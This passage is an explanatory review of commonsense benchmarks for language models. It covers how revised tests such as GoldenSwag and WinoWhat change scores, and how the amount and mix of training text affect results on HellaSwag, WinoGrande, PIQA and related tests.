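Researchers have tried to fix both benchmarks. Chizhov and colleagues made a smaller version of HellaSwag, called GoldenSwag, by removing questions with bad grammar, nonsense in the passage or correct ending, or more than one good answer. They also removed many questions whose endings differed greatly in length, and every question that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the passage. This left 1,525 questions, or 15% of the original.

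The smaller models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while the larger ones scored higher. When they weren't shown the passage, the smaller models scored below chance. Some of this follows from how the questions were selected, because the researchers removed the ones these models could guess and then tested the same models on the rest. Testing a model outside the original ten would be a fairer check of whether the remaining questions can still be guessed.

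Some of the labels used to create GoldenSwag are also doubtful. Claude had found additional good answers in 21% of the questions. For the later version of the paper, two people and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for such answers in 100 questions. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, agreement was 0.07 between the two people and 0.03 between the model and each person. The researchers then stopped using the category of additional good answers. The two people agreed much more often on the single best ending, at 86%.

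*WinoWhat* reworded WinoGrande's public questions so that the blank comes last. A question about who had less time to get ready for school might now end "the one with less time to get ready for school was ___". Five language models wrote the new sentences. The researchers checked these by hand and corrected 433, and they dropped 82 of the original questions as faulty. Every model tested did worse on the new version. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70%.

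To test whether memorization was the reason, they also reworded 100 of the original Winograd schemas, which many models have probably seen, and 100 official WinoGrande test questions, whose answers are not public. The table gives the average scores of the ten Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT models they tested.

| | Original wording | New wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, public questions | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 |
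| WinoGrande, official test questions | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 |
| Original Winograd schemas | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 |

Rewording lowered scores almost equally on the public WinoGrande questions and the official test questions. Models that had memorized the public questions should have lost more on those, so memorization probably contributed little. Scores fell much more on the original schemas. This is consistent with memorization, since those schemas appear widely on the web, but some of them were also easy to solve by association.

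The researchers ran a more direct test on Meta's first Llama models, which were trained on text similar to RedPajama's. These models did not do significantly better on the 22 questions found in RedPajama than on the others, but with so few questions, only a large effect would have been detectable.

The researchers suggest that scores on WinoGrande dropped 9 points because models had relied on quirks of the original sentences, but they also changed the scoring. In the original version, they added up the log-probabilities of the words after the blank, which are the same words whichever option fills it. The new version has no words after the blank, so they scored the option itself. This gives a common or short name an advantage over a rare or long one, even if the model has understood the sentence. The researchers consider the new method a better measure and acknowledge that it could explain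 the drop. Because the wording and scoring changed together, the result cannot show that models understand less than their original WinoGrande scores suggest.

Other tests change the question itself. In *HellaSwag-Pro*, Li, Li and colleagues wrote seven types of variants of commonsense questions, 11,200 cases in all, to test whether models know the underlying facts or only familiar phrasings. Some variants led to wrong answers. GPT-4o, for example, answered one original question correctly but failed on variants that required the same knowledge.

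### Whether the scores predict anything else

A flawed test can still be useful if models that do well on it also do well elsewhere. Gevers and Daelemans tested this with 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They ran the models on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa and PIQA, a revised version of each (including GoldenSwag and WinoWhat), and eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. These eight tasks covered beliefs, emotions, sarcasm, what a speaker implies, time and physical events.

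Spearman's correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Three of the four revised tests ranked the models much as the originals did, while WinoWhat ranked them differently from its original, WinoGrande. None of the revisions predicted the other tasks reliably better than its original. WinoWhat's correlation with False Beliefs, a task about characters who are mistaken about something, was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

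Scores on the original benchmarks predicted performance well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The clearest positive correlations were with False Beliefs and with TRIP, which is about whether a series of physical events makes sense. Several correlations were negative for implicature, what a speaker suggests without saying it. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on another task by six places on average, compared with about 7.7 if the two rankings of 23 models were unrelated. Choosing a model by its benchmark score would therefore often be little better than choosing at random.

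Models that score well on everything will produce positive correlations even if common sense has nothing to do with it. Gevers and Daelemans therefore adjusted for model size, model family and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics, logic and science. After this adjustment, none of the correlations was statistically significant, though 23 models are too few to rule out a real effect.

They also predicted the scores of each model family from those of the other five, first using only size and the unrelated tests and then adding the commonsense benchmarks. They measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score, and negative for worse ones. Adding the benchmarks raised *R*² for accuracy from −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. The benefit was smaller for presupposition, which is about what a sentence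 takes for granted. For sarcasm and for CEI, a test of what speakers feel, *R*² stayed below zero.

Benchmark scores therefore do help predict performance on some kinds of everyday inference. They may predict other tasks poorly partly because of the tasks themselves. CEI had only 31 questions, so one lucky guess raises a score by about 3 points, and no benchmark could predict such scores very well. Gevers and Daelemans also suspect that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because, like the benchmarks, they ask which option fits a described situation.

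Overall, scores were less correlated between tests on the same subject than between tests on different subjects. If each test measured reasoning about its own subject, Social IQa scores should correlate most with scores on tasks about beliefs and emotions, and PIQA scores with scores on tasks about physical events. A higher Social IQa score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at social reasoning in particular.

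## Do scores rise when models are trained on more text?

Scores on commonsense tests usually rise when a model trains on more text, but the gain depends heavily on the test. In one experiment, a small model gained 4 to 5 points on HellaSwag with each doubling of its training text. On WinoGrande the gain is typically closer to one point per doubling, and in some experiments it is too small to detect. Repeating the same text a few times can work almost as well as adding new text.

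### What a fair test requires

Measuring the effect of more text requires training the same model several times on the same kind of text, changing only the number of tokens, and testing every version in the same way. Few experiments do this, because training large models is expensive and the number of tokens is hard to change on its own. Training on twice as much text also takes twice the compute unless the model is half the size.

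The size of a corpus also differs from the number of tokens a model processes, since training may repeat some of the text. The claim that GPT-4 improved because of a larger dataset is about corpus size, while most experiments report tokens processed. The stated size of a corpus can also overstate how much distinct text it contains. DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text, has 4 trillion tokens, but *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that roughly 80% of it is duplicates.

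Another difficulty is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which improves the model. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training, has not had the full benefit of this, so it tends to do worse than a model whose developers planned from the start to stop at that point. Comparing a checkpoint with the finished model therefore exaggerates how much the additional text helped. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that an influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how well models perform when trained on less text for this reason.

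Comparing finished models such as BERT and RoBERTa is the least fair test of whether more text raises scores, because their developers changed several things at once. Chinchilla and Gopher, two DeepMind models, are more alike but differ in size. Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is fairer, since the model's design and size stay the same. The fairest test is an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained one model design on different amounts of new text but kept the number of tokens processed the same.

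### BERT, RoBERTa and the first learning curves

In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared language models on seven kinds of commonsense test, including HellaSwag and the Winograd schemas. They scored each answer by its average log-probability per word. One test had two versions, so the averages below cover eight sets of questions.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Average score |
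|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 110 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 53.7% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 117 million | 40 GB | 52.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 3.3 billion tokens | 59.5% |
| XLNet-large | 340 million | 33 billion tokens | 59.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | about 340 million | 160 GB | 67.0% |
| People | – | – | 94.5% |
| Guessing | – | – | 41.6% |

RoBERTa-large was trained on the most text and had the highest average score. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn more common sense from larger training sets. They write that RoBERTa did best on every task, although XLNet-large scored higher on one of the eight in their results.

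The other models fit this conclusion less well. XLNet-large was trained on ten times as much text as BERT-large and did no better on average. The smallest GPT-2 was trained on far more text than GPT but scored lower, which the researchers attribute to the model being too small to make use of it. GPT was trained on books and GPT-2 on web pages, so the kind of text may also have mattered. RoBERTa's developers changed BERT's vocabulary and training task as well as its corpus, so its lead over BERT could come from any of these changes.

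Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, varied the amount of text more systematically. They tested RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, three at each size, along with the published RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. One of their tests, BLiMP, measures grammar using pairs of almost identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. A model is right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The table averages the three models at each size.

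| Words of training text | BLiMP score | Points gained per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 58.6% | – |
| 10 million | 72.0% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 78.4% | 1.9 |
| 1 billion | 81.8% | 1.0 |
| 30 billion | 85.4% | 0.7 |
| People | 88.6% | – |

Models learned most of the grammar tested from 100 million words or fewer, about as much language as a child hears, but they needed far more text to learn common sense. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to work out what the pronouns in Winograd-style sentences referred to, using only the numbers a language model produces internally as it reads them. If the classifier succeeds, the model must have encoded information that helps with the task. The models had made 90% of their eventual improvement on tests of sentence structure by about 10 million words, but they improved noticeably on the Winograd sentences only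 between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

A fill-in-the-blank test built from ConceptNet, the database of everyday facts behind CommonsenseQA, gave a similar result. The share of blanks that a model's top guess filled correctly rose by more than 5 percentage points when the training text grew from 1 billion to 30 billion words.

The kinds of training text also changed at that step. The models trained on up to 1 billion words saw only Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages. The late rise on the Winograd sentences could therefore come partly from the added sources. The researchers also warn that the Winograd dataset was small and its results noisy. When they repeated the analysis with a method that also measures how hard the information is to extract, the classifiers failed to learn the Winograd task at all.

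An earlier study by Raffel and colleagues (2020) found nearly the opposite. Their models did about as well on language-understanding tasks with 500 million tokens of text as with 34 billion. But every model processed 34 billion tokens in training, so the one with the smaller corpus was trained on it almost seventy times. Zhang and colleagues had instead stopped training their smaller models once they no longer improved on held-out text. Their 2020 preprint took this difference as a sign that, within reasonable limits, the amount of different text might matter less than the amount of training. The two sets of models also differed in design, so the comparison could not settle the question.

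### Chinchilla and Gopher

By 2022, developers had spent several years making models larger while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find out whether this was a good use of compute. They concluded that it was not, and that developers who double a model's size should also double its training text.

Chinchilla and Gopher were trained with about the same compute, but Chinchilla is a quarter of the size and was trained on nearly five times as much text. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The training text for both models came from the same collection.

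| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 81.8% | 81.8% | 0.0 |
| Social IQa | 50.6% | 51.3% | +0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 80.8% | +1.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 79.3% | 83.7% | +4.4 |
| WinoGrande | 70.1% | 74.9% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% | +7.6 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 71.6% | 82.3% | +10.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no examples in the prompt) | 52.8% | 67.0% | +14.2 |

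Chinchilla did better than Gopher overall, but it gained least on common sense. It leads by an average of 2.3 points on the five tests that Hoffmann and colleagues group under common sense, and by 14 points on trivia. This would make sense if a model can learn a rare fact only when the fact appears in its training text, while even 300 billion tokens contain many examples of everyday events such as people mopping up spills.

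Some of the differences are also less certain than they look. The 0.7-point difference on Social IQa could easily be due to chance. Gopher scored 71.1% on WinoGrande when Li, Kuncoro and colleagues tested it, and using that score would reduce Chinchilla's lead to 3.8 points.

Chinchilla would presumably have scored even higher if it had been as large as Gopher, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the additional text. Other changes make that effect look larger. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In an experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes clearly improved training without any additional text. Chinchilla's mix of sources was also slightly different, with 30% books instead of 27%. The researchers also warn of contamination, though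 they worried about it less for the commonsense tests than for tests of text prediction.

More parameters can also make up for less text. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, trained on 270 billion tokens, about a fifth as many as Chinchilla. It scored 80.2% on HellaSwag, 82.0% on PIQA and 73.0% on WinoGrande, slightly ahead of Chinchilla on PIQA and within 2 points of it on the other two. It used more compute than Chinchilla, but a high score on these tests evidently did not require a trillion tokens.

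### Predicting the effect of more text

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results of their smaller training runs. It predicts a model's loss, the average negative log-probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. A lower loss means better predictions. The formula is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and for limited text. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For Gopher, this gives

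$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(2.8 \times 10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3 \times 10^{11})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993$$

and for Chinchilla

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937$$

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.031, and the additional text lowers it by 0.088. A drop in loss from 1.993 to 1.937 raises the typical probability a model gives the right token from 13.6% to 14.4%. The difference is small for any one token, but it applies to every token a model reads or writes.

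Under the formula, each doubling of the text removes about 18% of the remaining penalty for limited text, so later doublings lower the loss by less. Doubling from 300 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.044, doubling from 1.4 trillion lowers it by 0.029, and doubling from 15 trillion lowers it by 0.015.

These constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's figures and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit is

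$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

With the new fit's unrounded constants, the predicted losses are 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's loss is still lower, but the gap shrinks from 0.057 to 0.026. The new fit therefore still supports DeepMind's advice to train on more text, although the estimated benefit of the additional text falls from 0.088 to 0.057.

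In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) examined whether test scores improve as loss falls. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same corpus and tested checkpoints on twelve datasets, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. At the same loss, the models scored about the same regardless of size, so a small model trained on more text could do about as well as a large one trained on less.

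This supports the view that more text improves common sense, since more text lowers the loss. But we cannot tell from GPT-4's scores whether OpenAI lowered the loss with more text or with more parameters. The relationship between loss and test scores also holds only for models trained on the same corpus, split into tokens the same way, and it is stronger for some tests than for others. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but only tied with it on PIQA.

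### Three generations of Llama

Meta's smallest Llama 1 model and its Llama 2 counterpart both have about 7 billion parameters, but the first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the second on 2 trillion. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report scores for both in *Llama 2*.

| | Llama 1, 7 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 76.1% | 77.2% | +1.1 |
| PIQA | 79.8% | 78.8% | −1.0 |
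| Social IQa | 48.9% | 48.3% | −0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 70.1% | 69.2% | −0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 33.6% | 57.8% | +24.2 |

Doubling the training text made almost no difference on four of the tests; three of those scores fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The CommonsenseQA score rose by 24 points. Llama 2 more likely got better at the test's format, for example at matching letters to options, than learned much more about everyday life, since that knowledge should have raised its other scores too.

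The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly three doublings beyond Llama 2. Meta compared the two models using solved examples in the prompt. WinoGrande scores rose from 73.3% to 76.1%, or about one point per doubling, and CommonsenseQA scores rose from 57.6% to 72.6%. The prompt made a larger difference on WinoGrande than the additional text did, since Llama 2 scored 69.2% without examples and 73.3% with them.

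Meta also changed the mix and filtering of its training text with each generation. The gains could therefore come from better text as well as more text. Where scores did not rise, the new mix may have cancelled out some of the benefit of the additional tokens.

### Checkpoints of a single model

Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids most of these problems. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), a study of training objectives, includes results for a 1-billion-parameter model at four points in training. The learning rate was constant over this period, so the later checkpoints did not benefit from a lower rate. The scores below are for the standard training objective.

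| Tokens processed | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | WinoGrande | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 39.0% | 67.9% | 40.0% | 52.5% | 19.6% |
| 250 billion | 44.4% | 69.8% | 40.3% | 52.2% | 21.8% |
| 375 billion | 46.3% | 71.0% | 41.5% | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| 500 billion | 48.3% | 71.1% | 42.3% | 53.8% | 20.1% |

The model's HellaSwag score rose by 5.5 points when the training text was first doubled and by 3.9 points when it was doubled again. Its PIQA score rose by 1.9 points and then 1.4. Its WinoGrande score started only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing and did not clearly improve with four times as much text. Its CommonsenseQA score stayed at chance throughout. Whether more text appears to improve this model's common sense therefore depends on the benchmark used.

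A small model may be unable to use more text in some respects. The same study also trained a model with 4 billion parameters. With one of the alternative objectives, it scored 50.4% on HellaSwag after only 125 billion tokens, while the smaller model scored 47.5% after 500 billion with the same objective. The two used about the same compute, but the larger model did better with a quarter of the text, the reverse of the result for Chinchilla and Gopher. This is consistent with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which favors more text for a model like Gopher, with about one token per parameter, but more parameters for a model that already has 500 tokens per parameter.

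*ZGCM-1* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter model much further, with 54 checkpoints between 40 billion and 4.19 trillion tokens. The table gives averages over five neighboring checkpoints.

| Tokens processed | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04–0.07 trillion | 24.6% | 53.8% | 50.7% | 19.0% |
| about 1 trillion | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 57.7% |
| about 2.5 trillion | 52.7% | 69.8% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
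| 3.67–4.18 trillion | 57.2% | 74.9% | 69.0% | 67.9% |

The model's developers point out that most of the improvement came before 2.5 trillion tokens. On WinoGrande, for example, the model had made 84% of its total gain by then. Whether returns were diminishing depends on whether gains are measured per token or per doubling of tokens. The HellaSwag score rose by about 6.6 points per trillion tokens between the second and third rows, but by only 3.2 between the third and fourth. Per doubling, the gains were nearly equal, at 7.7 and 7.1 points, but each doubling took twice as many tokens as the one before.

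Some of the rise probably doesn't reflect better common sense. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% on HellaSwag after about a trillion tokens, less than the 1-billion-parameter model had scored after 250 billion. The larger model probably hadn't learned less about everyday life. The checkpoints had to write out their answers without having been trained to respond to questions, and the scores may have risen partly because the model got better at writing out answers. That would also explain why the CommonsenseQA score rose from chance to 57.7% within the first trillion tokens.

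The kind of text also changed during those first trillion tokens. The developers had ordered ordinary prose from simple to complex vocabulary, so the early checkpoints had seen only the simpler part. The rows from 1 trillion tokens onwards give a fairer comparison. They cover almost two doublings, as do the results for the 1-billion-parameter model, so the average gains are comparable.

| Points gained per doubling | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande |
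|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 125 to 500 billion tokens | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters, about 1 to 3.9 trillion tokens | 7.5 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

The gain on WinoGrande is small in both cases and uncertain in the second. To save time, *ZGCM-1* used 1,004 questions from HellaSwag but at most 200 from WinoGrande and PIQA. With 200 questions, a score near 66% has a margin of error of more than 6 points. Averaging five checkpoints reduces this error only slightly, since all five were tested on the same questions.

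### New text or more passes over old text

In all of these checkpoints, the number of tokens processed rises with the amount of distinct text, so they can't show whether a model needs new text or just more training. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch several times, using the same training settings and sampling text from the same cleaned collection of web pages. In one pair of runs, both models processed 200 billion tokens, but one was trained on 10 billion tokens repeated twenty times and the other on 200 billion different tokens. They made a similar comparison with 1 trillion tokens processed, and trained two more models to test whether training on the same text twice does any harm.

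| Different tokens | Times read | Tokens processed | WinoGrande | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 20 | 200 billion | 60.1% | 47.7% |
| 200 billion | 1 | 200 billion | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| 200 billion | 2 | 400 billion | 65.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 billion | 1 | 400 billion | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| 50 billion | 20 | 1 trillion | 65.2% | 55.4% |
| 482 billion | about 2 | 1 trillion | 68.1% | 57.1% |

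The top two rows are the best evidence that a larger corpus improves commonsense scores. The model design, text source and compute were the same, and the WinoGrande score rose by 5.5 points, or 1.3 per doubling, with twenty times as much distinct text. That is more than chance would normally produce, even though Yang and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. In the larger comparison, nearly ten times as much text added 2.9 points, or 0.9 per doubling, but that gain could partly be luck. WinoGrande is the only commonsense test of the six, and the others cover science and trivia. In the smaller comparison, scores rose most on the two trivia tests, by 7.4 and 10.8 points, much as they had with Chinchilla.

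More text did not always help. The model trained on 400 billion different tokens scored 1.7 points lower on WinoGrande than the one trained on 200 billion. The difference is within the margin of error, so the extra text probably did no harm, but it had no visible benefit either. Training twice on 200 billion tokens also worked about as well as training once on 400 billion. This agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. Further repetition helps less and less, and after about forty passes it adds little. A developer with a good corpus can therefore train for several times as long before running short of text.

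Synthetic text can provide some of the benefit of a larger corpus. Yang and colleagues trained a model on pairs of related documents from the 10-billion-token sample and had it write 75 billion tokens of new documents. Adding these raised the WinoGrande score by 1.9 points, about a third of the gain from the additional real text. The new documents contained no outside information, and 15% of them had factual errors, compared with 2% of the real ones. Doubling the number of parameters instead, with the same 10 billion tokens, raised the score by 2.9 points but used about twice the compute.

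*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how good a model can get when its training text is fixed but its compute is not. Most of the experiments used only 200 million tokens. The researchers used regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training text, and combined the predictions of several models. On PIQA and two science tests, the best combination did 9% better on average than the best single model without regularization, with no additional training text.

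## Does it matter which text is used, as well as how much?

The choice of training text can change a commonsense score about as much as doubling the amount of text. In one set of experiments, models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens scored from 52.7% to 61.4% on HellaSwag, depending on the mix of topics and kinds of web page in their training text. But text that helps on one commonsense test may not help on another, and a popular filter that raises scores on science tests also slightly lowers scores on several commonsense tests.

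### From web crawl to training corpus

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers discard most of it before training. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how one widely used public corpus, FineWeb, came out of this archive, and *GneissWeb* (2025), which builds on FineWeb, lists the steps:

1. A program extracts the readable text from each page's code.
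2. Basic filters remove adult sites, pages that a language classifier does not recognize as English, and pages full of repetition.
3. Deduplication removes pages that are nearly identical to others.
4. Simple rules borrowed from C4, an older corpus, remove more poor text.
5. FineWeb's developers add further rules of their own.

Deduplication is the least obvious of these. A program breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two pages have in common:

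$$J = \frac{\text{runs found on both pages}}{\text{runs found on either page}}$$

If two copies of a news story each contain 500 different runs and share 450 of them, *J* is 450/550, or 0.82. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so a method called MinHash gives every run a random-looking number and keeps only the lowest number on each page. The chance that two pages have the same lowest number is exactly *J*. Repeating this with many different numberings gives a good estimate of *J* from a short list of numbers per page.

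After each of steps 3 to 5, models trained on the remaining text scored higher. The final FineWeb dataset contained 15 trillion tokens. To make a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, its developers had a Llama 3 model grade the educational value of sample pages, then trained a classifier to imitate the grades. A strict cutoff kept 1.3 trillion tokens and a looser one kept 5.4 trillion. The strict version has less than a tenth of FineWeb's text, but training on it raised the average test score by about 2%.

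The last step is mixing, in which developers decide what share of the training text should be web pages, code, books, encyclopedia articles and so on.

Readers can learn almost nothing about these decisions from a token count, which can also refer to different stages of the same project. One research group started with 1.64 trillion raw tokens, had 200 billion left after filtering and deduplication, and trained each model on 29 billion. A count can also include duplicates. FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page found in several crawls can appear in the corpus several times.

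### Twenty-five corpora

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models, each on one of 25 corpora that differed in their sources, filters and deduplication. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. The seed set a model's starting parameters and the order of its text. Every fully trained model processed 100 tokens per parameter, so those of the same size processed the same amount of text.

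The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether developers can choose a corpus by testing it on small models. When they ranked the 25 corpora by the average scores of models with 150 million parameters, they picked the better corpus for the billion-parameter models in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The differences between corpora are therefore largely real and carry over across model sizes. Predictions were less reliable for some individual tests. Predicting HellaSwag results took much more compute than predicting results on science questions, and Social IQa was hard to predict at any size, so small experiments are a poor guide to which text helps with social situations.

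The three seeds also show how much scores vary by luck. For some corpora, the standard deviation between billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed was as high as 2 points on most tests. If two corpora each have that much variation, and a researcher trains one model on each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} = 2.8$$

points. The difference would have to exceed about 5.5 points to be clearly more than luck. Two points is the high end, so smaller differences can be real too, but a gain of a point or two from a single pair of models is weak evidence.

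### Tutorials, hobbies and HellaSwag

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, looked for the kinds of text that help most with particular tests. They sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics, such as health or travel, and 24 formats, such as news articles or tutorials. Then they trained 512 tiny models on random mixes of topics and another 512 on random mixes of formats, using a billion tokens for each model. They used the results to build a formula that estimates, from a model's training mix, how well it will predict the right answers to a test. Finally, they searched for the mix with the best estimate and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 29 billion tokens of it.

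They did this for HellaSwag and for MMLU's exam questions, and got very different mixes. The table gives the percentage of each topic or format in these mixes and in the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier selects.

| | Original text | Mix for HellaSwag | Mix for MMLU | FineWeb-Edu filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 16.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 12.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
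| Science and technology | 4.1 | 2.3 | 26.3 | 15.8 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 20.2 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 1.9 | 16.8 | 9.7 |

The next table gives the scores. The first two mixes combine the best topics with the best formats. The DCLM filter is a classifier that favors pages resembling a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. ARC-Easy is a test of school science.

| Training text | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | CommonsenseQA | Social IQa | ARC-Easy |
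|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 57.5% | 71.3% | 56.1% | 59.0% | 49.9% | 62.2% |
| Mix for HellaSwag | 61.4% | 74.0% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| Mix for MMLU | 54.1% | 69.9% | 55.6% | 58.6% | 48.3% | 71.4% |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 56.0% | 69.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% | 47.9% | 71.9% |
| DCLM filter | 59.0% | 70.5% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 50.7% | 71.4% |
| DCLM filter and mix for both tests | 63.1% | 74.3% | 57.6% | 62.7% | 49.8% | 73.4% |

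The data mix chosen for HellaSwag beat the one chosen for MMLU by 7.3 points on HellaSwag and 4.1 on PIQA, but lost to it by 7 points on ARC-Easy. The PIQA result is more interesting because the researchers had not chosen the mix with that test in mind. The differences on WinoGrande and Social IQa are small enough to be due to chance.

Text about tutorials and hobbies may help because it describes ordinary physical actions in order, which is the kind of knowledge both tests require. But both tests draw heavily on how-to websites, so a model trained on more tutorials may only be more familiar with the way they are written. If its common sense had improved in general, its Social IQa score would probably have risen by more than 0.4 points.

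The FineWeb-Edu filter raised the ARC-Easy score by almost 10 points but lowered HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa by 1.4 to 2 points each. It halved the share of text about home and hobbies and cut the share about sports by four fifths. When Wettig and colleagues copied only the filter's mix of topics and formats, and picked pages at random within each, they got 84% of its average gain over nine tests. The filter's measure of quality therefore mostly reflects the subject and kind of writing. The DCLM filter's mix accounted for only 35% of its gain.

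In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in a separate experiment. Their billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 2.5 points higher on science and 0.7 points lower on common sense than the ones trained on RefinedWeb, a web corpus without the educational filter. The commonsense difference is tiny, but it was nearly the same (0.9 points) in models a quarter of the size.

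### Better text compared with more text

In the checkpoints of a billion-parameter model described in the previous section, each doubling of the training text added an average of 4.7 points on HellaSwag and 1.6 on PIQA. Switching from the original text to the mix for HellaSwag added 3.9 points on HellaSwag, a little less than one doubling did, and 2.7 on PIQA, almost as much as two doublings. Combining the DCLM filter with a good mix added 5.6 points on HellaSwag, slightly more than one doubling.

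These conversions are rough because the two studies used different models and ways of testing, and the checkpoints had already processed over 100 billion tokens. A model that has processed only 29 billion probably gains more from a doubling, which would make the gain from the better mix smaller by comparison.

The two kinds of improvement also overlap, because a better mix contains more of the useful text. Tutorials made up 3.6% of the original text, or about 1 billion of the 29 billion tokens. In the mix for HellaSwag they made up 20.2%, or 5.9 billion. To train on that many tutorials without changing the mix, a model would need

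$$\frac{5.9\ \text{billion}}{0.036} \approx 163\ \text{billion}$$

tokens in all, more than five times as many. But changing only the formats raised the HellaSwag score by just 3.1 points. Training on five times as much text, about two and a half doublings, should raise it by 12 points or more at the rate above. A model evidently learns much of what it needs for HellaSwag from pages that aren't tutorials.

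Larger models can also gain a lot from better text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from the DCLM-baseline corpus did about as well on 53 language tasks as Llama 3 8B, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens with 6.6 times as much compute. However, the tasks cover far more than common sense, and the two models differed in other ways.

The formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and tokens cannot account for such gains because it counts all tokens equally. Test scores can even improve while loss gets worse. With the FineWeb-Edu filter, Wettig and colleagues' model became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with loss rising from about 2.49 to 2.69, but its average score on the nine tests rose from 51.6% to 54.2%.

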